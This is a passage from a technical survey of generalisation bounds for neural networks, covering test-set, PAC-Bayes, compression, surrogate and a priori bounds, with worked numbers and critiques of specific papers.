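On BeaverTails, every non-LoRA bound is within two percentage points of the test error. Every LoRA bound is vacuous, even with 300,000 examples, because the LoRA files contain between 0.8 and 28 million bits. Yet the LoRA judges make fewer mistakes than the others on all four datasets, and roughly half as many on Egida. As with PAC-Bayes bounds on MNIST, the judge with the best guarantee isn't the most accurate. Lamb and colleagues found that the length of the update affected the bound more than the size of the judge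 did.

These bounds use a file that contains only an update to the base model, so they are valid only if the base model is independent of the labelled examples. Outsiders can't check this when a developer keeps its training data secret. The LLaMA2 bounds avoid this problem because their file contains every weight, which makes them valid whatever text the model trained on.

The guarantee for a judge also assumes that the responses it monitors keep coming from the same source. The old bound no longer applies if the developer updates the monitored model or changes its system prompt, or if users start asking different kinds of questions. The developer then has to compute a new bound from fresh labelled examples.

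## If the bound comes after training, why not use a test set?

A developer who has to wait for the end of training anyway could hold back some labelled examples and count the trained network's errors on them. This count gives a *test-set bound*, which doesn't depend on the network's size, its weights or how it was trained. A *training-set bound* uses the same examples for learning and for the guarantee. It is usually far looser, so it needs some other justification.

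### The exact bound

Suppose a network with population risk p makes k errors on m independent test examples. If training never used these examples, each one is like the toss of a biased coin, and the probability of k or fewer errors is

Σ (m choose i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)^(m−i), summed over i from 0 to k.

The bound is the largest p for which this probability is at least δ. If the network's risk were higher, the probability of it making this few errors would be below δ. The calculation goes back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls the bound "essentially, perfectly tight", because it fails for almost exactly a fraction δ of test sets unless the population risk is very small.

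If a network makes 50 errors on 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.01, we can say with 99% confidence that its risk is at most about 0.69%. A network with a risk of 0.69% would make 69 errors on average, and would make 50 or fewer only 1% of the time. The table compares this bound with the results of simpler formulas, and includes an example with a tiny test set at 90% confidence.

| Formula | 50 errors in 10,000, δ = 0.01 | 1 error in 18, δ = 0.1 |
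|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 0.69% | 20% |
| kl inequality | 0.75% | 24% |
| PAC-Bayes kl bound with posterior equal to prior | 0.88% | 35% |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 2.0% | 31% |

Langford also warns against the common practice of reporting the test error plus or minus two standard deviations. A network with no test errors then gets an interval of width zero, which implies that its true error rate is zero. The exact upper bound on the error rate, given no errors on 10,000 test examples, is 0.046%.

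### What held-out data offers

Dziugaite and Roy's best bound on two-class MNIST was 16.1%, for a noisy network with a test error of 3.4%. An error rate of 3.4% on the 10,000 MNIST test images is enough to bound the risk below 4%, even at 99% confidence. Adding those images to the 60,000 training images instead would shrink a complexity term proportional to 1/√n by only 7%.

A test-set bound requires only the network's predictions, so an outsider can compute it for a model whose weights are secret. The bound also holds when the training data come from a different population, as long as the test examples come from the population where people will use the network.

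Some newer training-set bounds need held-out data as well. Golikov questions their practical value, because anyone with such data could "just use it directly".

### When labels are scarce

The network can't learn from examples held out for the test set, but a smaller test set gives a looser bound. If the network gets 0.5% of the test examples wrong, the upper bound on its true error rate is 0.69% with 10,000 examples, 1.3% with 1,000 and 3.3% with 200. Someone with only a few dozen labelled examples can spare very few for testing.

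Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, studied this situation with datasets of 30 and 60 examples. The task was to separate two classes of points on a line. To find how tight each bound could get, they trained neural networks on 80,000 such tasks to produce the prior, the posterior and, for some bounds, the form of the bound itself. They then compared the average bounds on 1,024 new tasks. This gave PAC-Bayes a large advantage that it would not have in practice, where nobody has thousands of similar tasks to learn from.

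The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than test-set bounds from the kl inequality, but the exact binomial test-set bound was tighter still. It was tightest with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing. However, the classifier trained on that 40% had roughly double the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes classifier, which was trained on all the examples, so choosing the tighter bound meant accepting a less accurate classifier.

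Part of the disadvantage of PAC-Bayes comes from its proof. When the posterior equals the prior, a PAC-Bayes bound amounts to a test, so it ought to be as tight as the exact test-set bound. Foong and colleagues proved that no bound from the standard PAC-Bayes argument can do better on average than the kl inequality without its extra ln(2√n) term. For one error in 18, this limit is 24% at best, compared with 20% for the exact test. It is still an open problem whether the argument can always reach this limit.

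Testing looks better even with only hundreds of labels. The safety judges adapted to the 792 examples of the Egida dataset had compression bounds of 36–40% on their error. If a developer trained a judge on half of those examples and it made 80 errors on the other 396, the exact test-set bound would be 24% at the same 95% confidence. The compression bound would be preferable only if training on half the data made the judge much worse.

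### Tuning on the test set

Langford's theorem requires only that the test examples be independent and that the developer commit to a network without knowing them. Repeated use of a test set breaks the second condition.

Suppose a team trains 1,000 networks before opening the test set, and the best makes 50 errors on 10,000 examples. The union bound gives each network a share δ/1,000 of the allowed failure probability δ, which raises the certified limit on the error rate only from 0.69% to 0.87%. More often, though, a team looks at the score, changes the network and tests again, so the later networks depend on the test examples. Even if the team learns only whether each new network beat the previous best, 1,000 tests could have led it to any of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ networks. A union bound over all of them certifies only that the error rate is below about 8.5%, though the true rate may be much lower.

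A training-set bound covers every candidate network at once, so it stays valid however the team chose its network, even if it chose by test score. Covering every candidate also makes the bound high from the start. On MNIST, the best compression bound without pretraining was 11.6%, worse than the 8.5% bound from the heavily reused test set. A fresh test set would restore the original guarantee if the team can afford the labels.

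Training-set bounds also have uses besides certification. A team can minimise a PAC-Bayes bound during training, whereas data used in training can no longer serve as a test set. Researchers also hope to learn from a bound why a network generalises. The binomial formula gives the same result for a neural network and a lookup table with the same number of test errors, so it can't explain why either generalises.

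### Whose error does the bound cover?

A bound may apply to a different network from the one the developer wants to use. The table lists the network that each kind of bound usually applies to.

| Bound | Network it covers | Data needed beyond the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based | The original network | None |
| PAC-Bayes | A noisy version | None |
| Compression | The version rebuilt from the file | None |
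| Test-set | Any network trained without the test examples | Labelled |
| Disagreement | The original network, through a surrogate | Unlabelled |

A test-set bound doesn't cover a network trained on all the labelled examples. Developers can train on 80% of the examples, test on the rest and then retrain on everything, but the bound applies only to the first network. The second is probably better, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Cross-validation, which repeats the split several times and averages the test errors, has the same problem.

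In 2005, Kääriäinen and Langford closed this gap in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, using the same disagreement argument that extends a compressed network's guarantee to the original. They certify a first network, the surrogate, with a test set, then train the final network on all the labels. To the surrogate's error bound they add a bound on how often the two networks disagree, measured on unlabelled examples. Disagreement, like error, is a yes-or-no event, so the exact binomial formula applies to both parts. Their theorem also covers noisy surrogates, including those with a PAC-Bayes bound. In the cross-validation version, the surrogate is chosen at random from the networks trained on the different splits.

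### Certifying a network through a surrogate

*Bound to Disagree* (February 2026) applied this idea to modern networks and to surrogates from several families of bounds. The target, the network the developer wants to certify, can be any network because its complexity doesn't appear in the bound. The experiments used a convolutional network on MNIST and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The disagreement sets contained 10,800 and 9,000 images respectively, and neither the target nor the surrogate could train on them. The table gives averages over five runs at 99% confidence.

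| Method | Bound, MNIST | Bound, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random coreset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Pick-To-Learn surrogate | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Surrogate trained on a selected coreset (best method) | 21.50% | 81.72% |
| Partition-based, without a surrogate | 86.55% | 90.58% |
| Norm-based, without a surrogate | 3.1 × 10⁸% | 3.8 × 10²¹% |
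| *Test error of the target, for comparison* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

The norm-based values come from a bound by Galanti and colleagues. That bound was close to 1 for small networks trained with the squared loss and weight decay. *Bound to Disagree* attributes the enormous values here to the cross-entropy loss, which makes the weights larger.

A *coreset* is a small part of the training set used in place of the whole. The tightest results come from choosing it at random and training a surrogate on it alone. Because the surrogate is not trained on the remaining examples, they serve as its test set, and the binomial formula gives its bound. The best of the new guarantees is therefore a test-set bound combined with a measured disagreement, as in Kääriäinen and Langford's. Other coreset methods use the data to select examples, so their bounds must account for that selection, and on MNIST the best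 of them is 12 times higher.

As with the compressed networks, disagreement makes up a large part of these bounds. The PAC-Bayes surrogate for CIFAR-10 has a test error of 11.33% and a bound of 14.04%. Disagreement adds 14.09 percentage points to the bound for the target.

The bounds would be much lower if the disagreement images had labels. With the same test errors, the exact binomial formula would directly bound the targets' error at about 0.68% on MNIST and 6.4% on CIFAR-10. The method is therefore most useful when labels are expensive, unlabelled examples are plentiful and the developer wants to train on every labelled example.

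This advantage disappears for cross-entropy loss. In these experiments, a small change in a predicted probability can change the loss by up to 10,000 times as much, so a bound based on the predictions alone is vacuous. *Bound to Disagree* instead compares the two networks' losses on held-out labelled examples, but those examples could also be used to test the target network directly.

The surrogate can also learn to imitate the target on the disagreement set, but its code length then counts in both parts of the bound. The paper reports results for this approach with two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Under the Huber loss, which cannot exceed 0.18 in this setting, DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059, and GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152.

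A developer who wants to replace a model with a quantised copy can also measure how often the two disagree. For the best 4-bit copies of both language models, the disagreement bound was about 2%, so switching to the copy can raise the error rate by at most about two percentage points. This holds even without a bound on either model's error rate.

### Dividing up the input space

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, aim to bound the original network without a surrogate or a test set. They divide the input space into regions, 200 in their main experiments, and count the training examples in each. Their computable bound is the training error plus a term that depends on these counts, the number of regions and the confidence level. They evaluated it on 30 published ImageNet networks with up to 645 million weights. With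 randomly placed regions, the bounds ranged from 40% to 56%. Regions based on the ImageNet validation images gave lower values, such as 30% for a large vision transformer with a test error of 20%.

The added term doesn't depend on the network, and with randomly placed regions it is 36.7 percentage points for all 30 networks. In the random-label experiments, Inception V3 reached a training error of 4.8% on ImageNet. Changing the labels doesn't move any image to another region, so the added term stays the same and the bound would certify an error rate of at most 41.5%. The actual error rate on random labels is 99.9%, so the theorem can't be correct as stated. The mistake is in a step of the proof that holds the trained network fixed and then treats its training examples as fresh random draws, although the network was fitted to those examples.

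*Bound to Disagree* points out that an earlier version of the work placed the regions by clustering the training images, although the theorem requires regions that don't depend on the training set. When *Bound to Disagree* used the disagreement set to place them instead, the bounds were 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10, close to the 90% error rate of random guessing. With random regions, the bounds were vacuous. The added term is larger on these datasets than on ImageNet because they are much smaller.

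Than and Phan also report a quantity that has a correlation of 0.986 with test error across six networks. It is a weighted sum of a network's error rates in the different regions, measured on the ImageNet validation set. One would expect a quantity computed from errors on held-out images to match test error closely.

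## Can a useful bound be computed before training?

To compute the whole bound before training, a user would need to know both the complexity term and the training error. The user can already fix the complexity term by capping the weight norms or the size of the compressed file. But these caps make the data harder to fit, and nobody knows how much harder until training ends. Several other methods leave training closer to normal, but they require strong assumptions about the network, the data or the optimiser.

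### Comparing a network with a linear one

Golikov offers what may be the first non-vacuous a priori bound for neural networks. It applies when the activation function is almost a straight line. ReLU multiplies negative inputs by 0, while a *leaky* ReLU multiplies them by a slope between 0 and 1. At a slope of 1, the activation leaves its input unchanged, so the network is a linear function of its input, however many layers it has. If the slope is 1 − ε, a small ε means the network is nearly linear.

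The trained weights of a linear network hold little information about the data. Suppose training starts from known weights and minimises the squared loss in very small gradient steps, on inputs whose coordinates have been rescaled and decorrelated (*whitened*). The final weights then depend on the training data only through d numbers, the correlations of the d input coordinates with the label, even if the network has millions of weights.

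Golikov uses this fact to construct a *proxy*, a simpler function that stays close to the trained network. The proxy has the network's leaky ReLUs but the weights of a linear network trained in the same way. A linear correction, which takes another d numbers, brings its outputs on the training data closer to the real ones. If f is the trained network and g the proxy, then

population risk of f ≤ margin loss of f at level γ + gap of g + (average |f − g| on new data + average |f − g| on training data) / γ.

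If each of the 2d numbers takes 32 bits, there are at most 2^(64d) possible proxies, and the counting bound gives

gap of g ≤ √( (2·32·d·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This term does not depend on the network's width or depth. The table gives its value at δ = 0.01 for the 60,000 MNIST training images, both at full size and shrunk to fewer pixels.

| Image size | Coordinates d | Counting term, 32-bit numbers | Counting term, 16-bit numbers |
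|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 × 14 | 196 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

At full size and 32 bits, the counting term alone is worse than guessing between two classes.

The other part of the complexity term limits how far the network can drift from its proxy. Golikov proves that the difference is at most a constant times ε², or a constant times ε without the linear correction. The constant depends on the depth, the size of the initial weights and the training time. To limit how much the weights grow without training the network, the proof treats the loss as if it never fell. The resulting limit grows exponentially with time in a two-layer network and becomes infinite after a finite time in deeper networks. The generalisation bound is therefore useful only for partly trained networks.

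A partly trained network can classify well because only the sign of its output matters. When the initial weights are tiny, the outputs stay close to zero for a long time, but their signs soon match those of the best linear classifier. By then the error rate has fallen a long way, while the squared loss has hardly changed. The margin level γ must also be tiny. Golikov sets it to at most the square of the initial spectral norm, so γ is at most one millionth if that norm is 0.001.

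The experiments used a two-layer network of width 64 that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9. On 7 × 7 images, the error bound was below the 50% expected from guessing at a slope of 0.999, and also at 0.99 if the first layer started as a rank-1 matrix. On 14 × 14 images, it was below 50% only with a slope of 0.999, 16-bit numbers and the rank-1 start. Under the same conditions, the bound for full-size images was slightly above 50%. Extra layers made the bound considerably worse, even on the smallest images.

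The theorem also assumes that the user knows the exact population correlations between pixels. Without whitening, the final weights would also depend on the measured correlations. For 7 × 7 images, this adds 1,225 numbers and raises the counting term from 0.13 to 0.49.

To see how much a sharper proof could help, Golikov trained both networks and measured their differences on training and test images. These measurements gave non-vacuous values down to a slope of 0.6, but only until the network began to use its nonlinearity to fit the data better than a linear model could. Such a comparison can show that a network is not much worse than its proxy, but not that it is better, which is the reason for using a nonlinear network.

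Even where the theorem works, it gives only the complexity term in advance, and the user still has to train the network to measure its margin loss. At a slope of 0.99, a plain linear classifier is also a simpler option. With 49 weights of 32 bits, it has a counting term of 0.10, and it requires no allowance for drift and no limit on training time.

### Assuming that the target is simple

The a priori estimates of E and colleagues for residual networks cover the training error too, because they assume that some network can represent the target function cheaply. Formally, the target f* must be an average of ReLU units, each pointing in a direction ω and multiplied by a coefficient a(ω). Its norm is the root mean square of these coefficients, for whichever such average makes this smallest. A network can imitate the average by using a finite sample of the units, and as in an opinion poll, the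 squared error falls in proportion to the sample size. For a residual network with L layers of m units, some choice of weights has a squared error of at most

16·‖f*‖² / (L·m).

With ten layers of 100 units and a target of norm 1, this part of the estimate is 0.016. With 60,000 examples the whole estimate is about 5.2, nearly all of it due to learning from limited data. A network of this size would need roughly 230 million examples to bring the estimate down to 0.1.

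A user who doesn't know the target could assume a value for its norm, but the guarantee would be only as reliable as that assumption. The training data can't confirm the value, because the norm depends on the target's behaviour at unobserved inputs. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, criticise a similar assumption because it is hard to verify even after training.

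### Very wide networks

Arora and colleagues make no assumption about the target and work from the training labels instead. Their bound covers two-layer ReLU networks so wide that training barely moves any single hidden unit. Gradient descent then behaves like regression with a fixed *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, the kernel is

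cos θ · (π − θ) / (2π),

which is 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 at 60 degrees and 0 at right angles. Let H be the n × n table of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, and y the list of their labels, each +1 or −1. Apart from a smaller term that also shrinks as n grows, the population risk is at most

√( 2·yᵀH⁻¹y / n ).

The square root of yᵀH⁻¹y is approximately the distance the weights move during training. Norm-based bounds usually require measuring this distance on the trained network, but here it can be estimated from the data before training.

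For two training inputs at an angle of 60 degrees, yᵀH⁻¹y is 3 if they have the same label. It is 6 if their labels differ, because the weights have to move further to tell similar inputs apart. For n random labels, yᵀH⁻¹y averages at least 2n, so the bound is typically 2 or more and rightly guarantees nothing. If the labels follow a linear rule y = w·x, where w has length 1, yᵀH⁻¹y never exceeds 9, and with 60,000 examples the leading term is at most 0.017. In experiments on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR, the formula's value rose along with the test error as Arora and colleagues replaced more of the labels with random ones.

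This bound needs no measured training error, since the theory also proves that gradient descent fits the training data. But the proof builds on a convergence result that requires on the order of n⁶ hidden units, multiplied by further factors greater than 1. With 10,000 examples, that is at least 10²⁴ units before constants. Real networks are far narrower, so for them the formula is a predictor of test error without a guarantee. Golikov's claim to be first could therefore still be right, and Golikov names this paper as the closest earlier work.

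A fixed kernel also removes much of what makes neural networks useful, because the hidden units keep almost the same features they had at the start. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) derives its kernel from the path that training takes. The kernel can therefore reflect what the network learns, but computing it requires training the network first.

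### How often does a random network fit the data?

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, start from the probability that a network with random weights happens to classify every training example correctly. This probability, P, is the *marginal likelihood* of the data. Suppose that training amounts to drawing random networks until one of them fits all the data. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the networks that fit, so the KL divergence is ln(1/P). With a failure probability of δ for the draw of the data and another δ for the draw of the network,

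−ln(1 − population risk) < ( ln(1/P) + ln n + 2·ln(1/δ) ) / (n − 1).

With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and P = 2^(−1,000), the bound puts the population risk below 6.9%. If the labels are random, P averages 2^(−10,000) over all possible labellings, and the bound is 50.1%, almost exactly the error rate of guessing.

The bound works with functions instead of weights. Every weight setting that produces a suitable function adds to P, so the number of equivalent versions of a network doesn't matter. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the KL divergence between distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the corresponding distributions over weights.

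No one can estimate a probability of 2^(−1,000) by drawing random networks and waiting for a success. Valle-Pérez and Louis instead use an approximation: the outputs of a very wide random network on a fixed set of inputs roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. They calculate its covariances from a formula, or estimate them by averaging over many random networks, and then estimate the probability that all n outputs have the correct sign. This last step uses *expectation propagation*, an approximation with no guaranteed accuracy. The computing time grows as n³, which limits the method to roughly 100,000 examples.

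They compared the results with trained networks of 19 architectures on five image datasets, each reduced to two classes. The bound rose with the share of random labels and generally ranked the datasets correctly when the training set was large enough. It also tracked differences between architectures. For example, on 1,000 handwritten Japanese characters, it correctly predicted that a convolutional network does better when it averages neighbouring values than when it keeps only the largest, and worst when it does neither.

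However, the theorem covers only networks drawn at random until one fits the data, and nobody trains networks that way. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments in which SGD finds particular functions about as often as random drawing would, but this similarity is unproved. Their calculation also gives the same value for every optimiser and every width. For a network trained in the usual way, the result is a well-tested estimate of the error rate, and it is a guarantee only if SGD is similar enough to random drawing and the approximations are accurate.

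### Limiting what training can learn by adding noise

Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, prove an a priori bound for a noisy version of gradient descent. In *Langevin dynamics*, the weights follow the gradient in infinitely small steps while random noise constantly disturbs them. The strength of the noise is the *temperature*, 1/β, so a large β means little noise. At any moment during training, the generalisation gap, averaged over the noise and the random initial weights, is at most

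√( (β·L₀ + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

where L₀ is the average training loss of the random initial networks. The user can measure L₀ before training. Neither the number of weights nor the length of training appears in the formula.

The proof uses PAC-Bayes, with the distribution of the initial weights as the prior and their distribution at time t as the posterior. The dynamics have a stationary distribution, which no longer changes once the weights follow it. It equals the prior multiplied by e^(−β × training loss) and rescaled. A version of the second law of thermodynamics guarantees that the KL divergence of the current distribution from the stationary one never increases. Combining this with the formula for the stationary distribution gives

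KL(posterior‖prior) ≤ β × (average initial loss − average loss at time t).

The distribution of the weights can therefore move away from the prior by at most β times the fall in training loss. Since the loss is never negative, this limit is at most β·L₀.

The theorem requires a smooth loss, which rules out ReLU. It also requires either Gaussian initial weights with matching weight decay, or hard limits on the weights with uniform initialisation within those limits. Covering a single training run instead of the average requires replacing L₀ with the largest loss possible at initialisation.

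The table gives the bound on the average gap for 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01. It uses an L₀ of 0.69, the cross-entropy of a two-class network whose initial outputs are close to zero.

| β | Bound on the generalisation gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.076 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 |
| 60,000 | 0.59 |

L₀ is about the same for true and random labels, and so is the bound. The random-label experiments do not rule out a useful bound, because strong noise can stop a network from memorising random labels. Expected test error on random two-class labels is 50%, so a gap of at most 0.076 at β = 1,000 keeps the average training error above 42%. The bound is useful if the same network can still fit true labels at that temperature.

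Two 2025 papers give reasons to doubt that a useful bound can be computed before training. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* examines a similar bound for networks drawn from the stationary distribution. To guarantee a generalisation gap of 0.01, β would have to be about 100, which implies a very large training error. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* adds that bounds of order √(β/n) are vacuous for overparametrised models once β exceeds n.

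Bounding the population risk before training also requires an upper limit on the training error at the chosen temperature. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (October 2026) proves that the training loss converges under Langevin dynamics for networks of finite width, whereas much of the earlier work on neural networks assumed infinite width or nearly fixed features.

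### Forecasting the bound for a larger language model

For language models, counting bits gives a useful complexity term before training, because the training text contains many more tokens than the model has weights. If a developer plans to train on 20 tokens per weight and then round each weight to 4 bits, the code length is 0.139 nats per token, regardless of the weights that training produces. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Azuma's inequality then gives a complexity term of about 3.5 nats, including the loss added by prediction smoothing, compared with a loss of about 11 nats for random guessing. The guarantee covers only newly sampled next tokens for contexts in the training text.

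The tighter bound of Finzi and colleagues has two main terms that the developer can also calculate beforehand, and they add up to 2.0 nats. What remains is the training loss, the damage from rounding and the variation in the loss between tokens, Σ. All three need a trained model, but developers can forecast the training loss from smaller models with a fitted scaling law. In this law, the loss falls towards a fixed minimum as powers of the model size and the amount of data. For Σ, Finzi and colleagues fitted

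Σ = 0.27 + 8,337·N^(−0.54),

where N is the number of weights. The curve gives 0.39 at one billion weights and 0.28 at 70 billion. At 4 bits per weight, this changes the bound by only about 0.04 nats, so even a poor forecast of Σ would do little harm.

The code length matters much more if the developer hopes for a code shorter than 4 bits per weight. The forecast then relies on Finzi and colleagues' curve, in which the information in a model grows as N to the power 0.5 ± 0.1. The next table assumes that their curve is exact at one billion weights and extends it to 100 billion, still at 20 tokens per weight.

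| Exponent | Bits per weight at 100 billion weights | Two main terms of the bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Within the stated uncertainty alone, the forecast more than doubles from the first row to the last. The power law that Qiu and colleagues fitted to requential codes requires the same kind of extrapolation.

A forecast of this kind has no guarantee, because no theorem limits the probability that the next model will depart from a curve fitted to smaller ones. In a bound, δ limits the probability that an unusual training set makes the inequality fail. The uncertainty in the table assumes that the curve keeps its shape. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why the information in a model grows so slowly, and that training curves of a different shape would have given a different rate.

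In Finzi and colleagues' own experiments, rounding did less damage as the Pythia models grew, but it failed on the largest one. They suspect the cause was a drop in the learning rate at the end of training, since this was the only model they took from that point.

Forecasts for larger datasets may also be unreliable for image classifiers. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that if the average error rate falls as n^(−α), where n is the training set size, their bound eventually falls at the same rate. Under a further condition, the bound approaches 1/(1 − α) times the error, which is twice the error when α = 0.5. In principle, one could therefore fit the curve on small training sets and extend it to larger ones. But on CIFAR-10, the measured error seemed to depart from a power law with batches of 32 images and followed one more closely with batches of 256.

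Even if the forecast is wrong, the developer can still get a valid bound by measuring the trained model and putting the results into the theorem, though the bound may be larger than predicted.

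## Do these bounds explain why neural networks generalise?

A bound certifies a trained network if it guarantees a low error rate on new data, but an explanation has to account for how training arrived at such a network. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) illustrates the difference with a test-set bound. As an explanation, even a very tight one amounts to the claim that the network does well on new data because it does well on new data. Nagarajan suggests that a proper explanation should use no more information than the learner had, which is usually just the training data.

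A loose bound can also be informative if it rises and falls with the real generalisation gap. Nagarajan and Kolter want a bound to be small, to change with width and depth as the real gap does, to apply to the network that SGD learned, and to grow with the share of random labels. In 2019 they knew of no bound that met all four requirements. They also want a bound to shrink as fast as the test error when the training set grows. The norm-based bounds that grew with the dataset fail this requirement badly.

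Conversely, an accurate prediction may explain very little. Nagarajan's thesis also estimates test error from unlabelled data, by measuring how often two separately trained networks disagree. The estimates were very precise, but they use no complexity measure, and a separate theory was needed to explain why they work.

### Implicit bias as the missing premise

Norm-based and compression bounds show that networks with small norms or short codes generalise. If we measure a trained network and find that it has a small norm or a short code, we can conclude that it generalises. But neither the bound nor the measurement explains why training found this network rather than one of the many others with the same architecture that fit the training data equally well and fail on new data.

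These bounds don't explain *implicit bias*, the tendency of a training procedure to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. For linear regression, we can work out this bias exactly. Suppose a model with two weights must output 25 for the input (3, 4). Any weights with 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 25 will do, including (−5, 10), which has length 11.2. Gradient descent changes the weights only by multiples of the input, so if it starts from zero, it can reach only multiples of (3, 4). The only multiple that fits is (3, 4) itself, which has length 5 and is the shortest solution. With more examples, gradient descent from zero still finds the shortest weights that fit all of them, if such weights exist.

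In this case the small norm has an explanation, but for deep networks Golikov knows of no solid reason why training should find compressible solutions. Finzi and colleagues can't explain why the information in a language model grows so slowly with its size. According to Nagarajan, researchers working on bounds typically leave such questions to optimisation theory.

The missing premise may not come from optimisation theory, though. Wilson argues that the biases of SGD can help but aren't necessary, because good solutions vastly outnumber bad ones among the weight settings that fit real data. In experiments Wilson cites, training on the whole dataset at each step worked nearly as well as SGD, and drawing random weights until some had a low loss also gave competitive results. If this holds for large networks too, the missing premise concerns the architecture, and we need to explain why so many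 of its weight settings represent simple functions.

### A good classifier without a useful uniform bound

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which uniform convergence gives a vacuous bound even when it is applied only to the classifiers that training could return. That is the smallest class that still covers the outcome of training, so even a perfect understanding of implicit bias could not narrow it further.

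Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise consists of D independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step to increase its margins on the n training examples. Its weights are then

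signal weights = 2n·u  
noise weights = the sum of (label × noise part) over the training examples.

The signal adds (2n·u)·(2u) = 4 to the margin on every input. The noise weights include a copy of each training example's noise, which adds about 32 to the margin on that example. On a new input, the noise contributes 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D), or about 1 for the D = 1,000n used in the table.

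| Examples | Margin from signal | Margin from noise | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4 | about 32 | 0% |
| New examples | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 0.004% |
| Training examples with the noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | 100% |

The classifier generalises almost perfectly, but it misclassifies every training example when the sign of the example's noise is reversed. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, this reversed dataset is as likely as the original.

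Uniform convergence lets us exclude an unlucky fraction δ of possible datasets, but we must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, at least one typical training set remains together with its reversed twin. The bound must then hold when the classifier learned from the original set is evaluated on the twin. That classifier has 100% error on the twin but a population risk below some tiny ε, so no uniform bound on the gap can be smaller than 1 − ε. This remains true even if we consider only classifiers that gradient descent returns, all of which have a population risk below ε.

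The training error on the twin is far higher than the population risk, so the gap there is in the harmless direction. The theorem rules out only *two-sided* uniform convergence, which limits the gap in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that existing techniques are two-sided and that making them one-sided is not trivial. Their result also covers bounds that give each classifier its own value, as norm-based and compression bounds do.

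The kl inequality behind PAC-Bayes bounds keeps the noisy network's population risk from being far above or far below its training error, even though the bounds look one-sided. Nagarajan and Kolter use this to extend their result to PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with fixed weights. For one standard way of removing the noise, the bound in their example cannot fall below e^(−3/2) − ε, or about 0.22. This limit is much lower than the 1 − ε in their original result, but a bound of 0.22 still cannot explain why a classifier makes almost no errors. The extension does not cover bounds on the noisy network itself, such as those of Dziugaite and Roy.

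Nagarajan and Kolter found the same failure in a neural network, without the artificial noise used in the linear classifier example. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to separate points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point radially onto the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, although the new dataset was as likely to be drawn as the original training set.

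They conjecture that SGD finds a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny distortions close to the training examples. These distortions hardly affect predictions on new data, but they cause uniform convergence to fail. Compressing a network or adding noise to its weights may smooth them out, which would help explain why the tightest bounds usually apply to a modified network.

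### Bounding a nearby classifier instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still do part of the work if we apply it to a surrogate that behaves much like the original. They split the gap into three parts:

gap of original = (risk of original − risk of surrogate) + gap of surrogate + (training error of surrogate − training error of original).

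Uniform convergence only has to bound the surrogate's generalisation gap. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights gives a surrogate that makes no errors. We then need to show that the noise weights change few predictions on new inputs, which follows from the distribution of the noise. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered the same surrogate and concluded that no uniform convergence bound could extend its guarantee to the original predictor. The two papers agree on the mathematics but differ over whether an argument that relies only partly on uniform convergence counts as a success for uniform convergence.

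Negrea and colleagues analysed a similar case where each input is a string of random bits. Their learner classifies every input correctly except copies of its training examples with every bit flipped. It has no training errors and a tiny population risk, but it fails on the flipped dataset, so two-sided uniform convergence again gives no useful bound. The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training example and redraws them at random for each prediction. It misclassifies a flipped example only if the redrawn bits happen to match, which has a probability of about 2^−k. The table shows their bound on the average gap of the original learner, for 60,000 examples of 784 bits each.

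| Bits forgotten per example | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 0.082 |
| 30 | 0.0026 |

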